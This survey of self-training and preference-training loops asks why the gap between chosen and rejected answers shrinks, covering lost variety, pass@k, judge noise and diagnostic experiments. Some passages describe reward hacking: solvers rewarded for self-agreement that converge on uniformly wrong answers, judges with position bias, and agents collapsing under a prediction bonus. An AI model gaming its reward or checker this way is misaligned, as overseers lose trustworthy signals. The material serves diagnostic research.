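Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to a problem. Eight are wrong in various ways, four are correct and use algebra, and four are correct and use a diagram. After training, all 16 are correct. If eight use algebra and eight use a diagram, the model has lost only its errors. If all 16 use algebra, it has also lost a method. Overall variety falls in both cases, and a checker gives all 16 solutions the same score either way, so the difference appears only in the variety among the correct solutions.

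Karouzos and colleagues made this comparison on six tasks with checkable answers, by measuring the distance between embeddings for all answers and then for correct answers only. The share of the lost variety that remained when they left out the errors depended heavily on the task. On IFEval, the instruction-following test, it was 83%, so most of the loss was a narrowing of good answers. It was between 57% and 64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and less than 10% on HumanEval, another programming test. (A comparison of program structure suggests more narrowing in code than the embeddings do.)

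Even where good answers became less varied, the absolute loss could be small. On GSM8K, about 8.5 of the base model's 16 solutions were correct, equivalent to 1.7 distinct solutions by a measure that counts similar texts as partial duplicates. After full training, about 15 of the Think model's 16 solutions were correct, and the trained models' correct solutions were equivalent to between 1.3 and 1.6 distinct ones. Most people would accept that loss of variety in exchange for more correct answers to grade-school arithmetic problems.

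Losing variety is worse when people reasonably want different answers. The Think model lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested moral and political questions. Such questions have no checker, and training on a judge with a 60/40 preference can remove the answer that 40% of people would have chosen. However, embeddings can't show which viewpoints are missing, and the Think model's answers on PRISM still often contradicted one another.

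In story-writing, the final Think and Instruct models won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model, but their stories were 63% less varied. The trained models are much better for someone who wants a single story, but someone who asks for ten will get ten similar ones. This similarity is also a problem for further preference training, because a model learns which answers are better by comparing ones that differ.

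## Has the model reached its limit or lost its range?

A small gap and flat scores in a training log can mean either that the model has learned all it can or that it has started writing the same answer every time. On tasks with checkable answers, researchers can tell which by giving the model many attempts at each problem and counting the problems it solves at least once.

### One attempt and sixty-four attempts

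That count, as a share of all problems, is called pass@k, where $k$ is the number of attempts. If a sampled answer to a problem is right with probability $p$, the chance of at least one right answer in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts.

Suppose half of a test set is easy for a model and half is hard. The table compares the starting model with two models that training might produce.

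| | Success rate, easy | Success rate, hard | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | 66.8% | 98.1% |
| Trained, range kept | 85% | 5% | 45.0% | 66.8% | 98.1% |
| Trained, range lost | 89.5% | 0.5% | 45.0% | 52.0% | 63.7% |

The two trained models are equally accurate on a single attempt, but the one in the last row has nearly stopped solving hard problems. Those problems can't be beyond a network of this size, because the starting model is the same size and could solve them.

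A preference loop would struggle to restore the lost range. With eight samples per problem, the model that kept its range solves 34% of the hard problems at least once, while the model that lost its range solves only 4%. A loop with an answer checker can't form a pair without a correct sample, so most hard problems drop out of training.

Pass@k measures which problems a model can solve but not how varied its solutions are, as Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*. They trained a small Qwen model on GSM8K in two ways, with GRPO and with fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct solutions. The GRPO model's correct solutions were about 15% less varied in wording, yet both models had a pass@32 of 97%.

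Their results also show why the comparison should include the starting model. On hard MATH problems, GRPO beat fine-tuning at one and two attempts. The starting model scored higher than both at every $k$, though its lead over GRPO was within the margin of error. GRPO therefore beat fine-tuning because it had lost less, without improving on the starting model.

### When checking stops helping

A model can train on its own answers only if it is better at recognizing good answers than at writing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a quantity they call the generation-verification gap. Let $J(f)$ be the average true quality of model $f$'s answers, and let $f_g$ be the distribution that remains after a verifier $g$ has filtered or reweighted them. Then

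$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f).$$

The generation-verification gap is the true improvement from filtering, whereas the judged gap is the difference between two of the judge's own scores. Suppose a model gets a problem right 60% of the time, and its self-check accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Then 77% of the accepted answers are right, so the generation-verification gap is 17 points. If the model improves to 90% and the self-check stays the same, 95% of the accepted answers are right, and the gap falls to 5 points because there are fewer errors to remove.

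The gap can close because the model has reached its limit, because the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, or because the model has lost its range and always writes the same answer to a given problem. Song and colleagues found that the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, at a rate that didn't depend on the model's capacity, while the answers became less diverse. When a different model checked the answers, the gap was larger if that model was more capable. A gap that has closed when a model checks its own answers may therefore reopen with a better verifier.

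Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap*, built on this idea to describe a whole training run. In their loop, the model writes 16 answers to each problem, scores them and discards those with low scores. It then fine-tunes on the remaining answer with the highest log-probability per token. The solver's uncertainty $U_s$ is the average negative log-probability of an ordinary sample, and the verifier's uncertainty $U_v$ is that of the selected answers. With $G = U_s - U_v$ for the solver-verifier gap, and slightly simplified notation, they assume

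$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -a_s\,(G - G_\infty), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -a_v\,(G - G_\infty), \qquad a_s > a_v.$$

The gap drives all improvement, and training stalls when the gap reaches a residual value $G_\infty$. Subtracting one equation from the other and solving gives

$$G(t) = G_\infty + (G_0 - G_\infty)\,e^{-(a_s - a_v)t}, \qquad U_s(\infty) = U_s(0) - \frac{a_s}{a_s - a_v}\,(G_0 - G_\infty).$$

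Suppose ordinary samples start at 30 nats, selected answers start at 20, and training stalls when the gap reaches 2. If the selected answers never improve ($a_v = 0$), ordinary samples level off at 22 nats. If the selected answers improve half as fast as the ordinary ones, training stalls with ordinary samples at 14 nats and selected answers at 12. The level at which ordinary samples stall therefore depends on how much the checking improves during training.

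Over ten epochs of self-training on several small Phi and Llama models, exponential curves fitted these uncertainties well, with $R^2$ above 0.9 in the main experiments. This is only weak support for the theory, since many quantities that level off smoothly look roughly exponential. The larger problem is that "capability" here means the model's confidence in its own answers. Confidence usually rose with accuracy, but two Phi models kept growing more confident on MATH after their accuracy started to fall. The same curve could fit both a model approaching its limit and one becoming confidently repetitive.

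Pass@k was more informative. Sun, Liang and colleagues measured it at the start, after five epochs and after ten. It rose for small $k$ and fell slightly for large $k$, so the models became more reliable while losing a little of their range. The researchers suggest this loss helps cause the plateau.

### Two rounds with a free checker

A cleaner test needs a judge that makes no mistakes and a training loop with no stronger model. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, built such a test using small programs that transform text. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gets two examples of a transformation and writes a program to perform it. An interpreter then runs the program on examples the model hasn't seen. In each round, the model attempts new tasks and is fine-tuned on its own programs that passed. This method is STaR rather than DPO, so it doesn't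 train on rejected answers.

Strozzi ran two rounds and tested the models on two sets of 200 tasks. The harder set included longer programs than any in training. The table shows each round's gain in pass@8, in percentage points.

| | Easier, round 1 | Easier, round 2 | Harder, round 1 | Harder, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run, six evaluation seeds | 6.4 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Four training runs, one evaluation seed | 7.2 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 2.8 |

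On average over the four runs, gains slowed on both sets. The evidence for the harder set is weak, because gains on that set didn't slow at all in the run with six evaluation seeds.

The comparison at 64 attempts is clearer.

| | pass@8, start | pass@8, after two rounds | pass@64, start | pass@64, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks | 46.0% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder tasks | 38.0% | 46.0% | 57.5% | 52.5% |

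The trained model solved more tasks than the starting model with eight attempts, but fewer with 64. At 64 attempts, the starting model led by 6 to 15 tasks out of 200 in all four training runs on both sets.

This is what "amplifies but does not compound" means. Self-training amplifies if the model more often produces solutions that the starting model could already find. It compounds if the gains get larger each round, or if the trained model solves more problems than the starting model can with many attempts. Strozzi saw neither sign of compounding, though only over two rounds.

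The paper's explanation that gains on the easier tasks slowed because little room for improvement remained doesn't fit its results very well. The starting model could solve 68% of those tasks in 64 attempts, and the trained model solved 53% in eight, so plenty of solvable tasks were left. Training had stopped making them solvable in fewer attempts, and some had become harder to solve.

A metric based on the training data would not have shown this, because the number of distinct correct programs per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05 over the rounds. Part of the rise is probably because a model that solves a task more often has more chances to solve it differently. The metric also excludes unsolved tasks, where the lost range would show up.

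### What five rounds did to accuracy, variety and transfer

Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, tested iterative DPO, iterative fine-tuning and a method that alternates the two. They trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters for up to five rounds on common-sense questions, GSM8K, MATH and short programming problems. In the first round, they always fine-tuned the model on the dataset's answers. In later rounds, they sampled 50 answers per problem from the model and sorted them into right and wrong by comparing them with the known answer.

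Accuracy rose under every method. With iterative DPO, Mistral-7B gained 9.2 points on GSM8K and 6.5 on the common-sense questions, but less than two each on MATH and programming. Accuracy generally levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds.

To test whether the models had learned to solve new problems, Wu and colleagues collected problems that a later Mistral model got right and the first-round model got wrong, then gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them, so training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The common-sense questions are weak evidence for this, because each has five options and random guessing would almost certainly find the right one in 64 attempts. Guessing is much less likely to explain the results on mathematics and programming.

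The study didn't test the later models with 64 attempts at the whole test set, so it can't show a pass@k crossover. It does show that variety fell under all three methods. Both right and wrong answers became more alike in wording and meaning, and the mathematical solutions used fewer distinct equations.

The results on generalization are mixed. After training on GSM8K, Mistral was tested on MATH algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. Iterative fine-tuning and the alternating method lowered its overall accuracy, while iterative DPO raised it. Wu and colleagues argue that DPO's gain came with a loss on the harder problems, because the difference in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels, divided by accuracy on the easiest, grew. But that measure also grows when only the easy problems improve. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70% on the easiest level and stays at 10% on the hardest,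 the measure rises from 0.83 to 0.86, although accuracy has fallen at neither level. The alternating method also made the outputs of Llama 2 70B, the one larger model, less varied, yet its accuracy on MATH improved.

### Plateaus without a loss of range

Self-training doesn't always narrow a model. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* describes three rounds on Gemma 3 4B. On a set of logic puzzles, *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports these results:

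| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 31.0% | 40.7% | 43.3% | 44.1% |
| pass@32 | 78.0% | 77.4% | 78.2% | 78.8% |

The gains shrank from 9.7 points to 0.8 while the range stayed the same, so the model hasn't collapsed. It hasn't reached its limit either, since it can solve another 35% of the puzzles given enough attempts. The training loop has become worse at turning these occasional successes into reliable ones.

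Training can also extend a model's range, at least for agents that work in several steps. *KARL* (2026) reports that after three rounds of reinforcement learning, a knowledge agent's best of two attempts beat the starting model's best of sixteen. On one category of tasks in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained model was slightly worse than the starting model with one attempt but four points better with 64 attempts. Whether a policy narrows or broadens may therefore depend on the training loop.

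### When every answer agrees and every answer is wrong

A plateau is most misleading when the model agrees with itself completely. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of plateau in *Survive or Collapse*, using one Qwen3-4B model in two roles. As the proposer, the model writes Python programs with inputs, and as the solver, it predicts what they print. A filter admits a program to the training pool only if the program runs and gives the same output twice.

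The solver trains by reinforcement learning with one of two rewards. One depends on whether the answer matches the program's real output. The other is the fraction of the solver's samples that give the same answer, so an answer shared by 12 of 16 samples earns 12/16. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tiny arithmetic language in which every valid program has exactly one output.

| Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, arithmetic language |
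|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 14% | 53% |
| Real output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| Real output | Off | Below 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | Off | Below 1% | 18–38% |

On Python, filtering led to a large improvement even when the solver never saw a true answer. Training failed without the filter, even with an accurate reward, because the pool filled up with programs whose output depends on details such as how Python displays decimals.

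The paper concludes that filtering the tasks matters more than the reward. In the arithmetic language, however, the truthful reward prevented a collapse without any filter. Pu and colleagues explain that this language already rules out ambiguous outputs, as the filter would. The filter also supplies outside information, since it runs every program.

Without the filter, once all 16 samples give the same wrong answer, each earns the maximum agreement reward, so GRPO has no reward differences to train on and the model stops changing. In the unfiltered Python runs, the agreement reward exceeded true accuracy by nearly 100 percentage points within about 200 steps. A preference loop in this state would have a gap of zero, perfectly consistent labels and no training signal, so its own metrics could not distinguish it from a loop that had converged.

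Average scores can also make the collapse look like a harmless plateau. When the filter let through 40% of invalid programs, accuracy at predicting outputs, the skill being trained, fell to 0.4%. An average that included other tasks was 32.9%, slightly above where it had started.

Even the healthy runs levelled off. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the pool, so the solver trained on old ones. Pu and colleagues attribute this plateau to the proposer's limited ability to generate new problems. Accepting invalid programs didn't help, and they suggest adding tasks from outside instead.

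### What would count as a true limit

A plateau belongs to a particular judge, set of prompts, source of rejected answers and amount of sampling. The model itself has reached a limit only if it gains nothing from a better judge, new prompts, older negatives or wider sampling. (SPIN's fixed target sets a different kind of limit, the quality of its dataset.)

A better judge can raise a plateau that looks like the model's limit. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own GSM8K solutions for five rounds. When the loop kept every solution with a correct final answer, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 86.6% by the third round, then slipped to 85.8%. When the loop also recomputed the arithmetic and checked the reasoning for contradictions, accuracy rose every round and reached 91.0%. The stricter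 check removed about a third of the solutions with correct answers, and training on the rest kept the model's solutions more varied. Some of the improvement may come from shorter reasoning, since the test cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, but the same limit applied to both loops.

Answers from a stronger outside model helped less consistently. Sun, Liang and colleagues replaced some of the self-selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3. Final accuracy on MATH rose by 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.2 for Phi-4-mini, but on GSM8K it barely changed for Phi and fell by 0.8 points for Llama.

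More prompts and more samples can also raise the plateau. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) reports experiments on tasks of varying difficulty in which accuracy often levelled off well below 100% after two rounds. Increasing either the number of questions or the number of answers per question consistently improved the results. Older negatives also added almost ten points to the win rate in the temporal self-rewarding experiments.

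Even wide sampling can miss problems that the model is able to solve. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that the share of MATH problems its loop covered, with eight samples each, rose from 37% to 56% over four rounds and then stopped rising. It attributes the plateau to the difficulty of the remaining problems. But a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 85% chance of failing all eight attempts, so the model may have been able to solve some of those problems.

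A problem may still be within a model's reach after 64 failures. *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) collected 197 problems that a plateaued model had failed 64 times each. Sampling 128 times solved one of them. Repeatedly correcting the model's failed attempts, with 64 continuations per problem, produced verified solutions to 147. This shows that pass@k can stay flat even when there is usable training data that ordinary sampling fails to find. It doesn't prove that the model could solve these problems unaided, because the corrections may have carried hints that it wouldn't have on its own.

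A drop in pass@k is easier to interpret. If the trained model solves clearly fewer problems in 64 attempts than its starting checkpoint, it has lost range, and the plateau can't be due to a limit on what the network can represent.

### How much of this applies to writing and chat

These comparisons are possible for programs and mathematics because a checker can count correct answers. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes computational generation-verification gaps of this kind from factual and aesthetic ones. Aesthetic quality is hard to measure objectively, so there is no agreed way to compute pass@64 for a poem.

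An outside judge's score for the best of 64 answers could be used instead, but judging errors inflate it, just as they inflate the judged gap. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, the top score among 64 equally good answers would be about 0.7 points too high, and the model would wrongly appear able to produce answers better than its usual ones.

People also want different things from a chat model. In the earlier example of a judge with a 60/40 preference, training almost eliminated the less popular answer while the average win rate rose. To measure range in chat, we therefore need to know which people each answer would satisfy, and a single quality score doesn't record that.

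The risk of narrowing carries over, because a training loop can reinforce the model's most common answers with or without a checker. The size of the losses may not carry over, because most of these experiments used small models, and many used fine-tuning or reinforcement learning instead of DPO.

Factual questions fall somewhere in between, since their answers are checkable but the model can misjudge them. Davidson and colleagues taught models invented facts and then trained them on updated versions. The models switched to giving the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new and the old. A self-rewarding model in this state could score a current answer and an outdated one equally, leaving no gap between them even though one is wrong.

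## Measurements and interventions that separate the readings

An engineer who sees the gap shrink can take eight measurements, mostly on answers and checkpoints that the training loop already produces. The table gives the expected result of each measurement under each reading.

| Measurement | Better negatives | Convergence | Lost signal | Lost variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected scores, one fixed outside judge | Both rise, rejected faster | Both level off at a high score | Both level off early or fall | Rejected rises to meet a flat chosen score |
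| Judged gap against scoring noise | Small but above the noise | Within the noise | Within the noise, unless the judge has a steady bias | Within the noise on most prompts |
| Label agreement on rescoring | High | Near 50% | Near 50%, or high with a steady bias | Near 50% |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | Well above 50% | Near 50% | Near 50%, or high with a steady bias | Near 50% |
| Distinct meanings per prompt | Steady | Steady | Steady | Falls |
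| pass@1 and pass@k | pass@1 rises, pass@k holds | Both flat and close together | pass@1 flat or falling, far below pass@k | pass@k falls below the starting model's |
| Policy change between rounds | Continues, and outside scores rise | Shrinks | Continues, but outside scores don't rise | Shrinks after a large early change |
| Gradient weight and direction | Direction consistent across batches | Weight near one half, direction cancels across pairs | Weight near one half, direction cancels across pairs | Direction close to zero on most pairs |

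None of the studies discussed here took all eight measurements on one run, so the table combines separate findings with inferences from the theory. Convergence and a lost signal look alike in five of the rows, because in both cases the judge detects no reliable difference between the answers. Experiments that change one part of the loop distinguish the two better.

The measurements require a fixed probe set of a few hundred prompts that are never used in training, with at least 16 answers to each prompt sampled from every checkpoint at the same temperature.

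### Scores, noise and labels

Researchers can compare scores across rounds by having one outside judge, with a fixed version and instructions, score the pairs from all rounds together in random order. With 500 prompts, four rounds and two answers per pair, grading every answer five times takes 20,000 judge calls.

The gap may shrink because scores are nearing the top of the rating scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that judge models often scored the chosen answers in a public preference dataset above 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones only slightly lower, with frequent ties.

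The outside judge also shouldn't be the model that picks the training pairs. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, trained a model to summarize hospital stays and used a small verifier model to choose the pairs. The share of claims that contradicted the patient's records fell from 10.7% to 1.9% when measured by that verifier, and from 11.6% to 6.4% when measured by GPT-4o, which was not used in training.

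In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on fresh pairs from the current policy, with several judges. With a weak judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons as scored by that judge, while their average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by more than ten points. Results from a few ordinary benchmarks should therefore accompany the judge's scores.

Judges' gradings are also noisy. If repeated gradings of the same answer have a standard deviation of $n$, and each answer gets $R$ gradings, the standard error of a pair's gap is $n\sqrt{2/R}$. With $n = 0.3$ and eleven gradings, that is 0.13. The gap must be measured with new gradings, because the ones used to select the pair exaggerate it.

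Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this noise for GPT-4o-mini, the judge behind the ninefold fall, and for GPT-4.1-mini. For each of 29 questions, each judge compared two good answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. The rate was 4% to 6% for the median question but more than 20% for eight of the 29. When the judges graded the answers separately, the average difference was only 0.19 or 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, which was not significant. It took eleven comparisons for the majority verdict to match the 50-comparison verdict 95% of the time.

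Label agreement comes from the same data. If each verdict is independently right with probability $p$, two verdicts agree with probability

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

An agreement of 82% then corresponds to labels that are right 90% of the time, and an agreement of 57% to labels that are right 69% of the time. Agreement can be low in practice. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured judges with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.8 is a common standard for good agreement. Over three runs on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, Llama 3.1 scored 0.265 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.507.

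High agreement is weaker evidence than low agreement, because the formula assumes independent errors. A judge that always picks the first answer will agree with itself perfectly as long as the order stays the same. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) documents judges with an alpha above 0.95 and a severe position bias. Swapping the answers exposes this bias but not a preference for long answers, which only a different judge, a checker or a person can reveal.

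### Predicting labels the model hasn't seen

If the labels follow some pattern, a model trained on half of the pairs should predict the labels on the other half. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) used this procedure to rank pairs by difficulty. They split a dataset at random, trained one model on each half with DPO, and computed each model's loss on the half it hadn't seen. They repeated this three times and averaged each pair's losses.

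The same procedure can compare rounds, although Gao and colleagues didn't use it that way. It involves splitting each round's prompts in half, training on each half, and measuring the share of held-out pairs with a positive implicit margin. Each split takes about as much compute as one more round of DPO. With 2,000 held-out pairs, the standard error is about one percentage point.

A high score is a good sign only if the model has learned the intended pattern. If always picking the longer answer predicts the labels equally well, the model has probably learned to favor length.

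A low score may mean that the labels are random or that the pattern is too hard for the model. Gao and colleagues favor the second explanation. Their models did better without the hardest pairs, and the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. They also flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, which didn't help, and concluded that mislabeling wasn't the main cause. But flipping labels only helps if more than half of them are wrong, so it wouldn't help if the labels were close to random. Running the test with a larger model is more informative, because if that model can predict the labels, they must follow a pattern.

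### Counting meanings

To count distinct meanings, have a model sort the 16 answers to each prompt into groups that say the same thing. An embedding model is cheaper. With $e_i$ for the embedding of answer $i$ among $K$ answers, Karouzos and colleagues computed the average distance between pairs,

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j),$$

which is close to zero when all the answers mean the same. For programs, they added an encoder trained on code, since general-purpose embeddings can miss differences in structure.

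The count depends on the temperature and the wording of the prompt. A model that writes the same plot every time might still produce several if asked for several. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) tested this and found that instruction-tuned models' stories were much less varied than base models', whether the models wrote a single story, brainstormed ideas first, or wrote several stories in one conversation.

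### Entropy of the text and entropy of the policy

Entropy, which measures how unpredictable something is, looks like a cheap substitute for counting meanings. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, estimates it from the text alone, without a language model. At each word $i$ of a document with $n$ words, let $\Lambda_i$ be the length of the shortest phrase starting there that hasn't appeared earlier in the document. The entropy rate, in bits per word, is

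$$\hat H = \frac{n\log_2 n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Lambda_i}.$$

In "the cat sat on the mat", the second "the" has $\Lambda = 2$, because "the" has appeared before and "the mat" hasn't. Every other word has $\Lambda = 1$. Repetition lengthens the phrases and lowers the entropy rate.

Mitchell fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for six rounds on documents the model had written. The entropy rate fell to 0.79 bits per word. For documents of 1,500 words, that is an average $\Lambda$ of about 13 words, so the text was repeating long phrases. When Mitchell trained each round only on the half of the documents with the highest entropy rate, the final rate was 1.43 bits per word, and the documents had 42% more distinct three-word sequences.

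Selecting documents by the entropy of the model's own token probabilities brought no significant gain in vocabulary or phrasing. After one round of fine-tuning, the standard deviation of this entropy across documents had dropped from 2.17 to 0.13, leaving almost no variation to rank them by. An engineer who relies on logged token entropy could have the same problem.

The text entropy rate takes less than ten milliseconds to compute for a document, but it has several limitations. When a model repeatedly rephrased documents instead of training on them, the average rate fell along with token entropy, but the two measures' rankings of documents within a round were unrelated. The rate also doesn't track ability. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 73% to about 65% with or without the filter. Mixing subjects can also mislead, because creative writing has a higher rate than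 scientific writing. The text and token measures correlated strongly across subjects but hardly at all within a single subject.

Two limits matter more for preference training. First, shorter texts give rates that are too high. Mitchell computes the rate on 1,500 words, but the answers in the temporal self-rewarding experiments averaged about 2,000 characters, or some 350 words. Second, the rate measures repetition within one document, so a model that wrote the same richly worded essay 16 times would score well on every copy. Mitchell mentions a variant that measures one text against another. It would pick up phrasing shared by the two answers in a pair, but nobody in these studies has tried that.

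Policy entropy can fail completely. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, studied image generators that turn noise into a picture in many small steps. At step $t$, the model predicts a mean, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise with a preset variance $v_t$. The entropy of that step, for an image representation with $d$ dimensions, is

$$\mathcal{H}_t = \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e\, v_t).$$

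Training changes the mean of the last step, which doesn't appear in the entropy formula, so the last step's entropy can't change. Suppose a one-dimensional generator ends half of its runs near −5 and half near 5, each with noise of variance 1. After training, all of its runs end near 5. The last step has an entropy of 1.42 nats both before and after training, but the generator no longer produces outputs near −5.

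Tan and colleagues found that policy entropy stayed flat during reinforcement learning while the images for each prompt grew more alike and the spread of their rewards shrank, as it does in a preference-training loop when the gap between chosen and rejected samples shrinks. To counter this, they measure how much the images differ after an image encoder has processed them, and reward the model for preserving those differences.

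Language models don't have this exact problem, because training changes their token probabilities directly. But token entropy can still be high when a model has many ways of wording one idea. Entropy can also recover when performance doesn't. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this in agents that earned extra reward for accurate predictions and collapsed into useless behavior.

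### Range, movement and gradients

Pass@k needs a checker and many samples. For example, making 64 attempts at each of 500 problems requires generating 32,000 answers per checkpoint. Pass@k is only an indirect sign of variety, so *SPS* (2026) also reports the similarity between solutions.

The KL divergence between successive policies measures how much the policy changed between rounds. It can be estimated by averaging $\log\pi_t(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)$ over answers that the older policy wrote, which takes only one pass of each model over existing text. A lower learning rate shrinks this estimate even if training has not converged, and noise can keep it large when the policy is not improving.

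Training the same round twice with different random seeds shows how much of the change is noise, though two seeds may not be enough. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness, using randomly selected pairs and a judge specialized in safety, benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points on average. The standard deviation was 15.9 because only some of the runs collapsed.

The gradient weight is easy to log as the average of $\sigma(-m)$, but it says nothing at the start of a round, when it is always one half. The direction takes more work. For a few hundred pairs, compute $g_w - g_l$, the difference between the two answers' gradients, without updating the model. If most of these differences are small, the answers are too alike. If they are large but cancel when averaged, the labels lack a common pattern. To measure the cancellation, split the pairs at random into halves A and B, average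 each half, and compute

$$\frac{\bar g_A\cdot\bar g_B}{\|\bar g_A\|\,\|\bar g_B\|}.$$

A split-half value near 1 means the halves push the model in the same direction, and a value near 0 means noise dominates. This test is an inference from the formula, because Wang and colleagues measured representations, not gradients, in the temporal self-rewarding experiments.

### Changing one part of the loop

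An experiment can show what causes the gap to shrink, while logs show only correlations. A suitable experiment trains several branches from the same checkpoint for one round, with the same number of pairs and steps and the same learning rate. One branch is left unchanged, each of the others has one change, and a judge that had no part in training compares them. Three seeds per branch are a reasonable minimum.

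| Change | If the model improves more than the unchanged branch | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected answers from the initial model | The current pairs lacked contrast, and headroom remained | Convergence, or chosen answers that have stopped improving |
| A better judge relabels the same pairs | The labels were at fault | The answers offer little to learn, or the new judge shares the old one's errors |
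| More samples or a higher temperature | Better answers were still within the model's range | Lost range, or a real limit |
| Harder prompts | The old prompts were used up | A real limit, or too few usable pairs on the new prompts |

The temporal self-rewarding experiments directly support using old rejected answers. The full method, which also upgrades the chosen answers, scored almost ten points higher than ordinary self-rewarding, and old rejected answers alone produced most of that gain. But a much worse rejected answer both increases the difference between the gradients and is easier to label correctly, so either effect could explain the improvement.

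Relabeling is a cleaner test because the answers stay the same, whereas a new judge that also selects the pairs changes both the answers and the labels. The best evidence that a new judge can rescue a failing run, the Llama-2 result from Wang and colleagues in *CREAM*, has this confound because the outside judge chose the pairs as well as the labels. A new judge may also favor the same style as the judge that evaluates the result, so people or a checker should confirm any gain on a sample.

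Drawing more samples automatically widens the gap between the best and the worst, so the wider gap proves nothing. In one variant of their work on hospital summaries, Liu and colleagues dropped their repetition penalties and the rule that both summaries in a pair must contain a similar number of claims. The difference in the verifier's error count between chosen and rejected summaries grew from 4.28 to 4.75, but the trained model got worse. GPT-4o found contradicted claims at a rate of 8.6% instead of 7.4%, and repetition increased fivefold. Raising the temperature may also widen the gap only by adding mistakes that the model wouldn't normally make.

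Before switching to harder prompts, an engineer has to know when the current ones have stopped being useful. *A-RSI* (2026) counts the prompts whose answers still earn different rewards and combines this count with accuracy to decide when to refresh the pool. The paper treats the count as a rule of thumb, not as proof of a plateau on new data. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) keeps solved problems in use by constructing wrong answers for them. By step 80, training had added another 443 problems to the solved set, and accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, had risen from 22% to 33%. Ordinary training probably accounts for part of that rise, but the result shows that a prompt can still be useful without natural contrast between its answers.

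### Shuffled labels as a control

Another branch trains on the same pairs but picks the chosen answer at random. With random labels, the expected DPO loss on a pair is lowest at a margin of zero, as it is for SPIN when the policy has reached its target, so on average training keeps the policy where it is. If real labels produce a clear gain and random labels don't, the real labels carry information, however small the gap between chosen and rejected answers. If the two branches perform equally well, the real labels contribute nothing that the test can detect. If real labels do worse than random ones, they are harmful.

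Liu and colleagues published a similar control. They picked two summaries at random for each of 1,513 prompts and assigned the labels at random. Over three seeds, the rate of contradicted claims, as measured by their verifier, was 10.3% after training on the random pairs, close to the untrained model's 10.7%, compared with 1.3% after training on the real pairs. Since the pairs changed as well as the labels, the experiment shows that the choice of pairs and labels together lowered the rate. A stricter control would have shuffled the labels on the original pairs.

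A shuffled control can mislead if the test was published before the model was trained. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reinforcement learning with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a public mathematics test, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test in training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other explanations involve the training algorithm and the strength of the model, and the review does not settle on one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment on newly generated calculations, where random rewards brought only marginal and unstable gains. It is therefore worth creating new test problems. These results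 come from reinforcement learning, and DPO may be less prone to the problem because shuffled labels pull its margin towards zero.

### Four invented runs with the same gap

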